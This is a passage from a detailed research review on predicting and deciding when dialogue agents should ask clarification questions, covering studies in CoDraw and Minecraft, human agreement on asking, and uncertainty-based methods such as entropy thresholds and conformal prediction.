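- An overhearer model only predicts when the drawer asked.
- An action-taker predicts what the drawer did to the clip art, but not whether the drawer asked.
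- An asking action-taker predicts both.
- A full agent plays the whole game and also writes its own messages. This remains an ideal.

If the conjecture is right, the asking action-taker should predict requests better than the overhearer.

### From clip art to a decision

All the models in the study share a core that turns the game state into a description of each piece of clip art.

1. The model starts with the 28 pieces that Madureira and Schlangen count in a drawer's palette. It represents each piece as a list of 256 numbers that encode which piece it is, whether it is on the canvas, its size, direction and position, and the pose and expression if it is a child.
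2. The language model BERT turns the latest exchange and the three before it into a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word.
3. In versions that receive the canvas, an image-recognition network produces a list for each region of the picture. The model puts these lists and the word lists into one sequence.
4. A Transformer decoder updates the 28 lists. (In a chatbot, this component generates text, but here it doesn't.) It uses self-attention to compare the pieces with one another, so the list for one tree can reflect that the palette holds two others. It then uses cross-attention to compare each piece with the words and the canvas.
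5. Small classifiers turn the updated lists into probabilities. For each piece, there are four yes-or-no predictions about the drawer's actions: add or delete, move, flip, and resize. For when to ask, the model averages all 28 lists and computes one probability.

Unlike the overhearer, the asking action-taker has action classifiers. Its training minimizes the sum of the penalties for its predictions about asking and about each type of action. Learning to act could help because a wrong prediction about resizing the dog, for example, also changes the lists that the asking classifier uses. In some versions, the asking classifier also receives the action classifiers' outputs, so it can use the model's uncertainty, such as a 50% chance that the drawer will add a certain tree.

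Madureira and Schlangen also trained an action-detecting model, which receives the canvas from before and after the drawer's actions. It only has to identify what changed, which is much easier than predicting the change. Including the later canvas is fair in CoDraw because a drawer can edit the canvas before sending a message.

### Little gain in when to ask

These are the test scores for a selection of the models. All of them received the palette and the conversation.

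| Model | Extra input | AP, when to ask | AP, what to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhearer | None | 0.384 | 0.697 |
| Overhearer | Canvas before and after | 0.378 | 0.694 |
| Overhearer | The drawer's actions | 0.372 | 0.711 |
| Asking action-taker | None | 0.378 | 0.753 |
| Asking action-taker | Its own action outputs | 0.393 | 0.751 |
| Action-detecting model | Canvas before and after | 0.416 | 0.733 |

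Learning to predict actions made almost no difference to how well models predicted when to ask. The four versions of the asking action-taker scored between 0.378 and 0.393, and the six overhearers that read the conversation scored between 0.372 and 0.388. Madureira and Schlangen don't report how much scores vary between training runs of the same model, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. They also gave every model the settings that worked best for the plain overhearer, which may have put the others at a slight disadvantage.

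The action-detecting model did better, with an AP of 0.416. The additional pictures don't explain this, because an overhearer with the same pictures reached only 0.378. A second version of the action-detecting model scored 0.409, so both versions beat all ten others. Training a model to work out what the drawer did seems to help a little.

This result is less useful for an agent than it looks, because the second picture shows what a human drawer had already done. An agent would have to use its own actions instead, which might be wrong in ways the drawer's were not.

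The plain overhearer also improves only modestly on the 2023 network, raising AP by 0.037 from 0.347, even though it has about nine times as many trainable parameters, receives the palette and can compare individual words with individual pieces.

### A clearer gain in what to ask about

Madureira and Schlangen then tested whether the models could predict which pieces a request was about. They used only turns where the drawer had asked for clarification, and the model gave each piece its own probability. A random ranking would score about 0.15.

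The palette alone gives an AP of 0.332, probably because drawers ask about the boy and the girl so often. Adding the conversation raises this to 0.697, and learning to act raises it further, to about 0.75. Here, predicting the actions worked slightly better than detecting them.

Learning to act may help with this decision because both tasks depend on finding the pieces the teller has just mentioned. Drawers usually add or move those pieces, and their questions are usually about them too. Madureira and Schlangen suspect that their action-takers may have learned little more than how to find the mentioned pieces. Knowing which pieces the teller mentioned would help a model predict what a question will be about, but it would help much less in predicting whether the drawer will ask one, since tellers also mention pieces in clear instructions.

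The action-takers also had more training. Before learning what to ask about, they had learned to act, apparently from all the training turns, while the overhearers learned only from the roughly 11% that contained a request. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing more of the game rather than from learning to act. An overhearer first trained on some other task using all the turns would be a better comparison, but the study didn't include one.

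### Building and asking in Minecraft

Shi and colleagues had already trained a model to act and ask in Minecraft, and their results do not support the conjecture. Their joint model chooses at each step to place a block, remove one, stop, ask for clarification or say something else. If it places a block, it also chooses a color and a cell. They compared it with the same network trained only to choose among building, asking and other talk.

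| | Trained to choose only | Trained to build as well |
|---|---|---|
| Requests predicted as "ask" | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Requests predicted as "build" | 22.1% | 8.6% |
| Requests predicted as other talk | 14.1% | 30.5% |
| Building turns predicted as "build" | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 80.1% | 72.3% |

The joint model was less likely to predict building when the builder had asked a question, but more likely to mistake the question for other talk. It also predicted talk at 17% of the turns where the builder only built, up from 6%. It seems to have become more likely to predict talk, but no better at predicting what the builder would say.

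The drop from 63.8% to 60.9% is too small to show that building does harm. It would amount to about five of the 163 requests in the test set. The two figures may also come from different games. Shi and colleagues label both as test results, but no whole number of requests out of 163 gives the published figure of 60.93%. That figure matches 92 out of 151, and their validation set has 151 requests.

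The network also got worse at building. Its F1 fell from 35.0% when it only had to build to 28.4% when it also had to decide whether to talk. Most of the drop was in recall, which fell from 28.3% to 20.9%, as one would expect if the model often talks when it should be placing blocks. The training penalty also gave a weight of 0.8 to the type of step and only 0.1 each to the color and the cell, so placing the right block counted for relatively little. In CoDraw, by contrast, adding the decision to ask barely affected the prediction of actions (AP was 0.755 with it and 0.769 without).

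The labels in the Minecraft data may also hide part of the connection between building and asking. Madge and colleagues found that human builders often act first and then check, asking questions such as "is this right?". Some builders also noticed a pattern as they worked and asked about it before the architect mentioned it ("Are we repeating the structure?"). None of the language models in their study used either strategy. Both kinds of question come from building, but Shi and colleagues classed the checking questions as other talk, so their score for asking would not show whether building teaches a model when to check its work.

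### Why acting made so little difference

The action-takers in CoDraw may never have had to fill in the missing details that were supposed to make them ask. When a drawer adds a dog, the model only has to predict that the dog will be added, not its size, direction or position, which are what drawers most often ask about. An instruction that leaves out the dog's size is therefore no harder for the model than a complete one.

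Madureira and Schlangen first tried to train a model that predicted every feature of every piece. But most pieces stay the same from one turn to the next, so the model could do well by copying the current state, and they switched to the simpler predictions. The conjecture has therefore not been fully tested in CoDraw. The Minecraft model has to choose a color and a cell, which makes it a better test in this respect, but it had far fewer requests to learn from.

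Madureira and Schlangen suggest that sparse actions may also have weakened the training signal. The model makes 112 predictions per turn, four for each of 28 pieces, while drawers took only 1.65 actions on average. The model still learned to predict actions quite well, so sparseness can't be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the encoders, BERT and an image network from 2015, are too old. A reviewer of the study suggested that stronger ones might give better results. Giving the overhearer the canvas didn't help it, and the image network may well be the reason. But the same encoders were good enough to predict actions and what to ask about. Performance on the validation games also stopped improving long before the models had memorized the training games, and changing the design didn't help. A larger model might have the same problem if the data is what limits performance.

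The training also treats every turn as a separate example. The model receives some of the earlier conversation but never experiences the results of its own choices. In contrast, a drawer who guesses the size of a tree may have to correct it later, and might learn from this to ask next time. Madureira and Schlangen therefore recommend trying reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and gets rewards for good results.

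All of these explanations rest mostly on one corpus. Madureira and Schlangen left out the SIMMC shopping dialogues because their requests are simulated and mainly concern which item the customer means. They also had no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear how well a person could predict another drawer's requests from the same information. (In the same study, a model trained only to act was less certain of its actions at turns where drawers asked, but this didn't predict requests well either.)

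### Stronger models since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison with a stronger model. But researchers have trained much stronger multimodal models, which work with both images and text, to act and ask in other tasks, and their results offer some indirect evidence.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a model to control a simulated household robot. A user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, and the robot could either carry out one of 116 skills, such as picking up an object, or ask a question. They used reinforcement learning, so the model experienced the results of its choices. When they rewarded it only for completing parts of the task, it performed close to random, so having to act, and failing without the right information, was not enough to teach it to ask.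 It did well only when they also rewarded useful questions.

Learning to act can even destroy a model's existing ability to ask. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with two billion parameters on 1,150 dialogues about ambiguous instructions, such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when there are several kinds of fruit. They then trained it together with a second network that controls a robot arm. Whenever this second stage changed the first model, that model lost its ability to resolve ambiguity and the robot failed every task. When they froze the first model and trained only the second network and a connecting layer, the robot succeeded in 93% of the fruit tasks.

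Acting and asking may still be compatible. The second stage used only complete instructions and contained no dialogue, so nothing in it reinforced the model's ability to ask. Madureira and Schlangen trained both abilities together, and neither got much worse. Lin and colleagues' full system also succeeded about as often when they gave it complete instructions from the start, but a success rate doesn't show whether the robot asked unnecessary questions.

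Similar losses are common in robot models. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the loss to the mismatch between robot recordings and the internet data the models first learned from, and reduce that mismatch by describing the robot's movements in words. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a standard robot model could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even in text alone, and prevents this by making the model's actions depend more strongly on the instruction. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead merges the trained robot model's parameters with those of the original model. These studies address general language ability, and a model that keeps it may still be bad at deciding when to ask.

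A separate classifier can avoid the conflict by leaving the acting model unchanged. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small classifier to decide when to call for help, based on the uncertainty in a robot model's outputs. The version trained on step-by-step labels called for help at 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% of steps in successful ones. But the labels marked any step where the robot was making no progress, whatever the reason. A robot that confidently picks up the wrong cup might not trigger a call.

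Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared training a separate chooser with further training of the whole system, in a text-only task where acting means naming the item a customer wants. Their method, BACE, freezes a language model that drafts both a question and an answer, and trains a chooser to pick one. In episodes that needed two questions, BACE asked exactly two and then named the right item 85% of the time. A single model trained to both decide and write with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did so 66% of the time. The separation may not explain the whole difference, because BACE also received a list of the items that were still possible.

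The model that BACE froze had learned to ask and answer together by imitating a program that always asked the right number of questions. The model asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one, so a single model can learn both, at least when the decision is this easy. It was easy here because the input listed the items that the customer might mean, and a clear episode listed only one. CoDraw's palette doesn't narrow the choice like this, and its drawers were not following a fixed rule.

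## How consistently people ask for clarification

A predictor can learn when people ask for clarification only if something in the recorded dialogue explains their decision. In 2023, Madureira and Schlangen listed regularity among the requirements for a dataset of clarification requests, meaning that requests should come from strategies the players follow and not from random or idiosyncratic behavior. Their network predicted requests in CoDraw so badly that they could not say the corpus met this requirement. A network may score low because it missed a pattern or because there isn't much of a pattern to find. Giving several people the same decisions helps to distinguish these explanations.

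### Three people and 90 moments from CoDraw

Madureira and Schlangen tried this in a 2024 pilot study. They randomly picked 90 moments from CoDraw, half of them moments when the original drawer had asked for clarification. Their three annotators were two student assistants from their lab and a volunteer who knew one of them. For each moment, the annotators saw the last one to three turns of conversation, the canvas and the palette. They chose up to four actions, such as resizing a tree, from drop-down lists, and typed a clarification request if they wanted to. Madureira and Schlangen had them choose actions so that they would think about what a drawer would have to do next.

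Individual annotators asked for clarification at between 36% and 85% of the moments. Even if the one who asked least had asked only when the one who asked most also did, the two would have made the same choice only 51% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much less often annotators disagree than they would if the same answers were assigned at random, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.10 among the three annotators and fell to 0.02 when Madureira and Schlangen counted the original drawer as a fourth. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs fell from 0.18 to 0.06. When annotators only had to recognize a request that a drawer had already typed, kappa was 0.92.

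The drop from 0.18 to 0.06 means more than it seems to. Four people make six pairs, and for all six to average 0.06, the three pairs that include the original drawer must average about −0.06. Since the drawer had asked at exactly half of the moments, this means that the annotators made the same choice as the drawer about 47% of the time. Tossing a coin would match the drawer 50% of the time. (With only 90 moments, the difference between 47% and 50% is well within chance.)

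The annotators' average F1 for asking was 0.51, measured against the drawers' decisions. This is not comparable with the best models' F1 of about 0.41, which Madureira and Schlangen describe as not much lower, because requests are more common in the pilot than in the ordinary CoDraw test games. Half of the moments in the pilot contain a request, so always asking gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. In the ordinary test games, where 11% of turns contain a request, it gives an F1 of 0.20.

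The annotators therefore did worse than a rule that needs no judgment, while the models did about twice as well as that rule. Someone who asked at random at 36% of the pilot's moments would have an F1 of 0.42, and someone who asked at random at 85% would have 0.63. Three people asking at random at the annotators' rates would average between 0.49 and 0.56, depending on the third person's rate, so an average of 0.51 is about what chance would produce.

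A small network can predict drawers better than the annotators did, but the annotators were not trying to predict anyone. They typed what they themselves would have asked, whereas a model is trained on 62,000 labeled turns to match the drawer. Madureira and Schlangen describe the annotators' results as an upper bound for overhearers that only read the dialogue, because the annotators also had to think about actions. Those results can't be a limit on prediction, since overhearer models reach an AP of about 0.38, well above the 0.11 of a random ordering. The drawers' behavior has some regularity that the annotators' own preferences did not reflect.

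Even when the annotators asked for clarification, their requests often differed in meaning from the original ones. Madureira and Schlangen compared the annotators' requests with the originals, using a measure on which two sentences with the same meaning score close to 1. The three annotators averaged 0.38, 0.29 and 0.36.

### Agreement in other settings

Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg (2013), in *Modelling Human Clarification Strategies*, found similarly weak agreement in a larger study of a different problem. They took 925 utterances from acted conversations between English and Arabic speakers using a speech translation system, and replaced whatever the system had misrecognized with "XXX". Three crowdworkers read each utterance and decided whether to ask about the gap or continue the conversation.

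When a single word was missing, the crowdworkers asked for clarification 38% of the time, and all three made the same decision in 39% of cases. Three people asking at random at that rate would all agree in 29% of cases. This gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.14, close to the 0.10 in the CoDraw pilot.

The study also gives some idea of why people differed. A simple classifier predicted individual decisions with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for always predicting that the person would carry on. Its most useful input was the annotator's guess about what kind of word was missing, and without these guesses its accuracy fell to 67.9%. People tended to ask if they thought the word was a noun or an adjective, or if they had no idea, and to carry on if they thought it was a function word such as "the". Two people can therefore read the same sentence, fill the gap differently, and make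 different decisions about asking. CoDraw has no record of what drawers guessed.

Agreement is higher in at least one other setting. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.48 between people for clarification in online emotional support chats. Only about 3% of the supporters' messages were clarification requests, so a few cases could change the figure considerably. According to Madureira and Schlangen, Shaikh and colleagues also thought the figure might be inflated. Still, it's a reason not to assume that people are equally unpredictable in every setting.

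### What drawers do when a detail is missing

The pilot compares people who were shown the same moment, whereas Testoni and Fernández compared many drawers who received similar instructions. They used keywords to sort the tellers' opening instructions by what information was missing, and counted how often the drawer's next message was a clarification request. They used only opening instructions so that nothing said earlier could affect the drawer's decision.

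| Opening instruction | Number | Drew a request | Share of those requests about the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece, with size and location | 3,805 | 7.6% | |
| One piece, no size | 1,388 | 19.5% | 40.0% |
| One piece, no location | 76 | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| One or more pieces, no size | 2,274 | 23.1% | 27.1% |
| One or more pieces, no location | 240 | 48.8% | 48.3% |

Drawers immediately asked for clarification after 23% of the 2,274 instructions that omit size, but only 27% of those requests were about size. They therefore asked for a missing size about 6% of the time and for a missing location about 24% of the time.

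Among instructions that name a single piece, drawers were more than twice as likely to ask for clarification when the size was missing, and six times as likely when the location was missing. The difference makes sense, because a medium size is often right or nearly right, but there is no comparable default for where on the canvas to put a piece. Yet in every row, most drawers did not ask about the missing detail.

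Keyword matching probably overcounts the gaps. One instruction in the "no size" group describes a bear at the left edge with its left arm cut off and the horizon cutting the bear in half, which would help a drawer work out the size. The count would also miss any drawers who asked later in the game.

A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of disagreement can limit a predictor. Suppose that 30% of instructions have a gap, that one drawer in three asks when there is a gap, and that 2% ask when there isn't. About 11.4% of turns then contain a request, as in CoDraw. A predictor that identified every gap correctly would rank all the instructions with gaps above the others, but only a third of those instructions would have led to a request, so its AP would be about 0.31.

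That is lower than the AP of the trained CoDraw models, even though this predictor never misjudges an instruction. The trained models can do better because they also learn which drawers tend to ask. The example shows that a predictor can have a low AP even if it is very good at recognizing what is missing from an instruction. It doesn't prove that the CoDraw models are close to their limit, because nobody knows the true proportions in CoDraw. Testoni and Fernández concluded that human decisions may not be the best thing for models to learn from, and built an agent that asks when it is uncertain.

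### Ambiguous references in Minecraft

Madge and colleagues checked whether ambiguous language led people to ask questions. They combined two existing annotations of the Minecraft games, one that records what each expression refers to and one that labels the questions. The 100 games with both annotations contain 182 clarification questions, 218 confirmation questions, and 40 references that experts had marked as ambiguous. Of the ambiguous references, 24 refer to something in the conversation, as "that" often does, and 16 to something in the block world.

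Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous reference that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question, which suggests that ambiguous references were not a common reason for asking. The builders were generally willing to ask, since 77% of the games contain at least one clarification question, but they mostly asked about details of the task. For example, when one architect wanted two orange blocks placed to the right of another block, the builder asked "how should they be oriented". Another builder, told to put an orange block below the last one, asked "diagonally or nah?"

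Language models sometimes asked for clarification when human builders had guessed. In one game, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder went ahead without asking, the architect objected that the phrase did not mean the block just placed, and the builder made a correction and then typed "like that?" When Madge and colleagues gave a model the same conversation, it asked which of two possible places the architect meant.

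Madge and colleagues conclude that people ask more about the task, while models ask more about ambiguous references. Their evidence is clearer for people than for models. Even the best model asked a relevant question about only five of the 16 references to the block world, and the others about three at most, with one person judging relevance. Where builders had asked about a missing color or orientation, the models in the published examples asked much the same thing at greater length. The prompt told the models to ask about unclear messages, but no one told the builders to, which may explain some of the difference.

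Newer models asked much less often in a similar setting. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instruction turns. When other pieces could be confused with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models were hardly more uncertain when asked to rate the possible pieces. The Minecraft results therefore don't show that language models reliably notice ambiguous references.

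### Clarification potential and clarification need

Madureira and Schlangen propose that research should distinguish an instruction's clarification potential from a particular person's clarification need. Suppose a teller mentions a tree without giving its size. The missing size is part of the instruction's clarification potential for any drawer with the same palette and canvas. But one drawer may draw a medium tree and wait for the teller's peek, while another wants a perfect score and asks immediately. Both understood the instruction equally well and noticed the same gap, but they differ in their clarification need. The recording shows only that one asked and the other didn't.

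Madureira and Schlangen use this to argue against learning when to ask by overhearing. A drawer's decision depends on things such as how confident they are in a guess, how much effort they want to make, and what they expect the teller to mention later. Little of this appears in the text. Training then treats the decisions of hundreds of drawers, each with their own reasons, as if one person had made them. Madureira and Schlangen call the result a "mixture of policies" and suggest that the signal a predictor needs may exist only in the players' minds.

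Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon raised part of this objection much earlier, in a 2011 book on dialogue systems. They pointed out that recorded text leaves out how uncertain the speakers were, and that a model trained on recordings cannot learn what would have happened if the speaker had made a different choice.

An overhearer model can still learn to find gaps in instructions, because clarification potential is at least partly visible in the words. This is why opening instructions with a missing detail drew more requests, and why the IGLU classifiers could find many unclear instructions from the text alone. But the model has much less information for predicting which people will ask about those gaps.

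The need for clarification is also hard to measure directly. To compare several people at the same moment in a conversation, researchers have to stop a recording and ask each person what they would do next, which makes everyone except the original drawer an overhearer. If each person plays the game instead, the conversations soon diverge and no longer share a moment to compare.

The annotators in the pilot may have disagreed with the drawers because people have different habits of asking, because overhearers decide differently from participants, or both. The annotators agreed with one another a little more than with the drawers, as one would expect if overhearing made some difference.

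### Weaknesses in the evidence

Madureira and Schlangen describe their pilot as preliminary. Three people from one lab's circle are not a representative sample of CoDraw players, and with 90 moments, the kappa for each pair of annotators has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The annotators also had no partner to answer their questions, received no score, and could not move the clip art. They saw an empty box for a request each time, which may have encouraged some of them to ask.

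For these reasons, the pilot's figures shouldn't serve as a precise ceiling for models. But agreement would have to be several times higher for human decisions to be a consistent standard, and a larger sample is unlikely to raise it that much. Stoyanchev and colleagues' results make it less likely that the low agreement is peculiar to these three people, although the annotators in that study dealt with missing words rather than actions.

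Another objection is that CoDraw players had little at stake. Madureira and Schlangen suspect that many crowdworkers had no real incentive to rebuild the scene perfectly, and effort varied widely between games. One teller peeked at the canvas and said nothing about a rocket that was facing the wrong way. Another sent two messages after peeking, about details as small as the position of a pair of sunglasses. One drawer's opening instruction didn't say which way a boy was facing, and the drawer drew him without asking. Another drawer responded to an incomplete opening instruction with several rounds of questions before drawing everything.

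If many drawers didn't care about the size of a tree, people with more to lose might ask more consistently. CoDraw therefore can't show how consistently people ask when mistakes matter. But this doesn't make CoDraw a better source of training data, because a model trained on it has to learn from both careless and careful players.

The main reason to doubt that people are irregular is that the player identities are missing. Without them, disagreement between people can look like inconsistency within one person. Suppose half of all drawers always ask about a missing size and the other half never do. Each drawer is perfectly predictable, but a model that can't tell them apart will assign a probability of 0.5 to a question on every such turn. With a record of each drawer's behavior in ten earlier games, the model could be right every time.

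The real drawers are surely less consistent than this, but the CoDraw network relies on their earlier messages, which suggests that personal habits play a part. Without player identities, researchers cannot follow one person across games to measure how large that part is. A corpus that included them might allow much better predictions of what a particular person will ask. Someone building an agent would then also have to choose whose habits it should copy, and accurate predictions of each person would not show which of them asked at the right times.

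## Using the agent's own uncertainty to decide when to ask

People disagree so much about when to ask for clarification that an agent may do better not to copy them. The main alternative is for the agent to ask when its own predictions are uncertain. For example, a model that draws clip art chooses a dog's size by computing a probability for each size. If the probabilities are close together, the model is guessing, so it has reason to ask, whatever a human drawer did at the same point. This approach needs only a model that has learned to act, not a record of people's questions.

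### Entropy

The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy. For three sizes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is:

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + p₃ × log₂ p₃)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 if the model is certain of one size and rises to 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely. If the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to small, 0.3 to medium and 0.2 to large, the three terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, which add up to about 1.49 bits. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, entropy is only about 0.57 bits.

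The agent asks when entropy is above a threshold that its designer has chosen. Testoni and Fernández tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 in CoDraw:

| Probabilities of the three sizes | Entropy (bits) | Asks at 0.3? | Asks at 0.7? | Asks at 1.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
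| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No |

A threshold of 0.3 is very cautious. If the two less likely sizes are equally probable, the agent asks unless it gives the likeliest size a probability of at least 96%. For thresholds of 0.7 and 1.1, the figures are about 87% and 73%. (The thresholds must be in bits. With natural logarithms, the entropy of three sizes can't exceed 1.099, so an agent with a threshold of 1.1 would never ask, and this one did.)

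The last two rows of the table show a weakness of entropy. In the last row, the agent has narrowed the choice to two equally likely sizes and would guess wrong half the time, but with a threshold of 1.1 it doesn't ask. In the row above, its best guess would be right 70% of the time, yet it does ask. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, which is not quite the same as the chance of a mistake. It also ignores how bad the mistake would be, which is why expected regret includes payoffs as well as probabilities.

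### Whether models are uncertain when people ask

Testoni and Fernández first checked whether a model's uncertainty predicts when human drawers ask. They used Kim and colleagues' drawing model, which cannot send messages. After each message from the teller, it scores all 58 pieces of clip art in the game and draws every piece that scores above zero, choosing its size, direction and position.

This gave them four measures of uncertainty. They used entropy for size and direction, and the scores themselves for the choice of pieces, since a low score means the model only just decided to draw the piece. Position is a pair of coordinates rather than a choice from a list, so they trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and measured how much the copies disagreed.

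A logistic regression on the four measures predicted human requests with an AP of 0.188, compared with 0.142 for a random baseline on the same games. Only uncertainty about which pieces to draw made a significant difference. Uncertainty about size made almost no difference, although drawers often ask about it. As the drawing model trained for longer, it drew better and became more certain, but its uncertainty did not become a better predictor of human requests.

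Madureira and Schlangen ran a similar test on the action-taker from their 2024 study. For each piece, they measured the model's certainty as the gap between its probability that the drawer will act on the piece and its probability that the drawer will leave it alone. The gap is 0 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 1 if either is 1. They scored each turn by its least certain piece.

The average score was 0.363 at turns where drawers asked for clarification and 0.525 at other turns. For individual pieces, it was 0.838 for those that a request was about and 0.952 for the rest. These differences are statistically significant, so the model tends to be less certain where people asked. But scores in both groups of turns span the whole range, and no cutoff separates the groups well.

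When Madureira and Schlangen used the turn scores to predict requests, AP was only 0.080, below the 0.113 of a random ordering, even though requests are more common at uncertain turns. The ranking probably put the most certain turns first. They do not specify the order, writing only that they used the scores "directly".

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If both groups of scores followed bell curves with the published means and spreads, ranking the most certain turns first would give an AP of about 0.08, as reported. Ranking the least certain turns first would give about 0.17, which is above chance and close to Testoni and Fernández's result, but less than half the 0.384 scored by the plain overhearer trained on people's requests.

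The agent's uncertainty is therefore a poor predictor of when people ask for clarification. But if people ask inconsistently, this is weak evidence about whether the agent's own questions would be useful.

### An agent that asks about size

To find out, Testoni and Fernández let the drawing model ask questions. They gave it the previous exchange as input so that it could use the answers, and trained it to change pieces already on the canvas. When the entropy of a piece's size is above the threshold, the agent fills in a template, "what size is the ___?", and it can ask about two pieces at once. A program looks up the true size in the target scene and replies with another template, such as "The tree is large", and then the agent draws.

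They compared this agent with the silent model and two others. One asks wherever the human drawer asked about size, and the other asks when a predictor trained on human requests, like the one Madureira and Schlangen built in 2023, outputs "ask". All use the same templates.

| When the agent asks | Correct sizes | Scene score (0 to 5) | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 | 0 |
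| Where people asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 | Not reported |
| When the trained predictor outputs "ask" | 80.1% | 3.34 | Up to 1.5 |
| Entropy above 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 | 1.1 |
| Entropy above 0.7 | 86.0% | 3.39 | 2.3 |
| Entropy above 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 | 3.5 |

With the lowest threshold, the agent chose the right size 87.3% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the model that never asked. Asking at the points where people had asked brought almost no improvement.

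Some of that difference comes from the number of questions. Most games contain no request about size, so an agent that copies people's size questions rarely asks one. In the games where it did ask, its questions raised the share of correct sizes by 6.2 points. The gain was 11.0 points for the agent with the lowest threshold, but that agent asked an average of 3.6 questions in each of those games. The trained predictor is at a disadvantage for a different reason. It learned from requests of every kind, so the agent asks about size even when the human drawer asked about position.

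Comparing agents is fairer when they ask about equally often. With a threshold of 1.1, the agent asked about one question per game and still beat the trained predictor, which asked up to 1.5. Testoni and Fernández also varied the number of questions directly. Asking based on uncertainty worked better than asking at random turns, even with few questions, while the trained predictor did about as well as random. The predictor seems to have helped by making the agent ask something, and its timing seems to have added little.

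Additional questions also bring smaller gains. With a threshold of 1.1, the agent asks about one question per game and does 5.5 points better than the silent model. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds another two and a half questions per game and 4.9 points. Human drawers make only about 0.9 requests per game on all subjects, so 3.5 questions about size alone might well annoy a real teller.

Letting the agent ask about size raises the scene score slightly, from 3.31 to 3.40, while human players reach 4.42 on the same version of the score. Size is only one of several features that count toward the score, which rises to 3.46 when the agent can also ask about direction.

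The result also depends on perfect answers. The answers come from a template that always names the piece and gives its true size immediately, whereas a real teller may be vague or reply late, like the one who added "dog looks small" at the end of the next instruction. Testoni and Fernández chose size partly because the correct answer is always one of three words. Position is much harder to describe, and drawers ask about it at least as often as about size.

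### Calibration and long conversations

An entropy threshold, like the thresholds for trained predictors, depends on good calibration. The silent drawing model was fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.10 between its confidence and its accuracy. Asking with a threshold of 0.3 cut the gap to 0.05.

Calibration is harder for ambiguous instructions, because a model trained on clear instructions has never had to assign uncertainty to an unclear one. Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, demonstrate this with a simple game in which a network receives two objects and one word, and has to pick the object the word describes. They trained ten networks on clear words only, then tested them on words that fit both objects, such as "yellow" for a yellow circle and a yellow triangle.

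A predictor should respond to such a word by giving each object a probability of 0.5. The logarithmic penalty used in training would then average 0.69. A single network's penalty was 1.71, so it must often have strongly favored one object without good reason. When Naszádi and colleagues combined all ten networks into an ensemble by averaging their probabilities, the penalty fell to 0.71. The individual networks were presumably confident about different objects, so their errors canceled out.

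They then trained an ensemble of ten small language models to build in Minecraft, using instructions that human builders had carried out. They tested whether the ensemble was more uncertain at turns where the human builder had asked a question. The best uncertainty measures reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.65 on the Minecraft test games and 0.63 on a smaller set of IGLU games, compared with 0.5 for chance.

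The ensemble did much better on instructions with known gaps. Naszádi and colleagues took clear instructions from the IGLU games and altered each one by deleting a color, deleting the number of blocks, or changing the color in a phrase such as "the red ones" so that it no longer matched the blocks. The table gives the share of pairs in which the altered instruction made the model more uncertain than the original did.

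| Change to the instruction | Ensemble, general measure | Ensemble, best measure | Single model, same best measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color deleted | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Number of blocks deleted | 79% | 88% | 63% |
| Reference to blocks corrupted | 66% | 83% | 56% |

The general measure averages entropy over everything the model writes. The best measures cover only the relevant part of its output, such as the color of each block, or the point where the model must stop or place another block. Naszádi and colleagues chose these measures after comparing many, so the measures' scores are probably a little too high.

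The model can therefore detect a gap when everything else stays the same, but it cannot reliably tell a clear instruction from an unclear one taken from a different game. Human inconsistency may explain part of this, since an instruction in the real games counts as "unclear" if a builder asked about it. Another cause is input length. Entropy rose as the conversation and the structure grew, even over a range of lengths where the model built equally well. A threshold low enough to catch a missing color early in a game would trigger needless questions later. A threshold that rises with input length might avoid this.

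### Conformal prediction

Testoni and Fernández tried several thresholds and reported the results of each. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead calculates a threshold from examples so that the agent succeeds at least as often as its designer requires. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

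In one KnowNo example, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and KnowNo records the probability of each. Using letters avoids the bias that comes from comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

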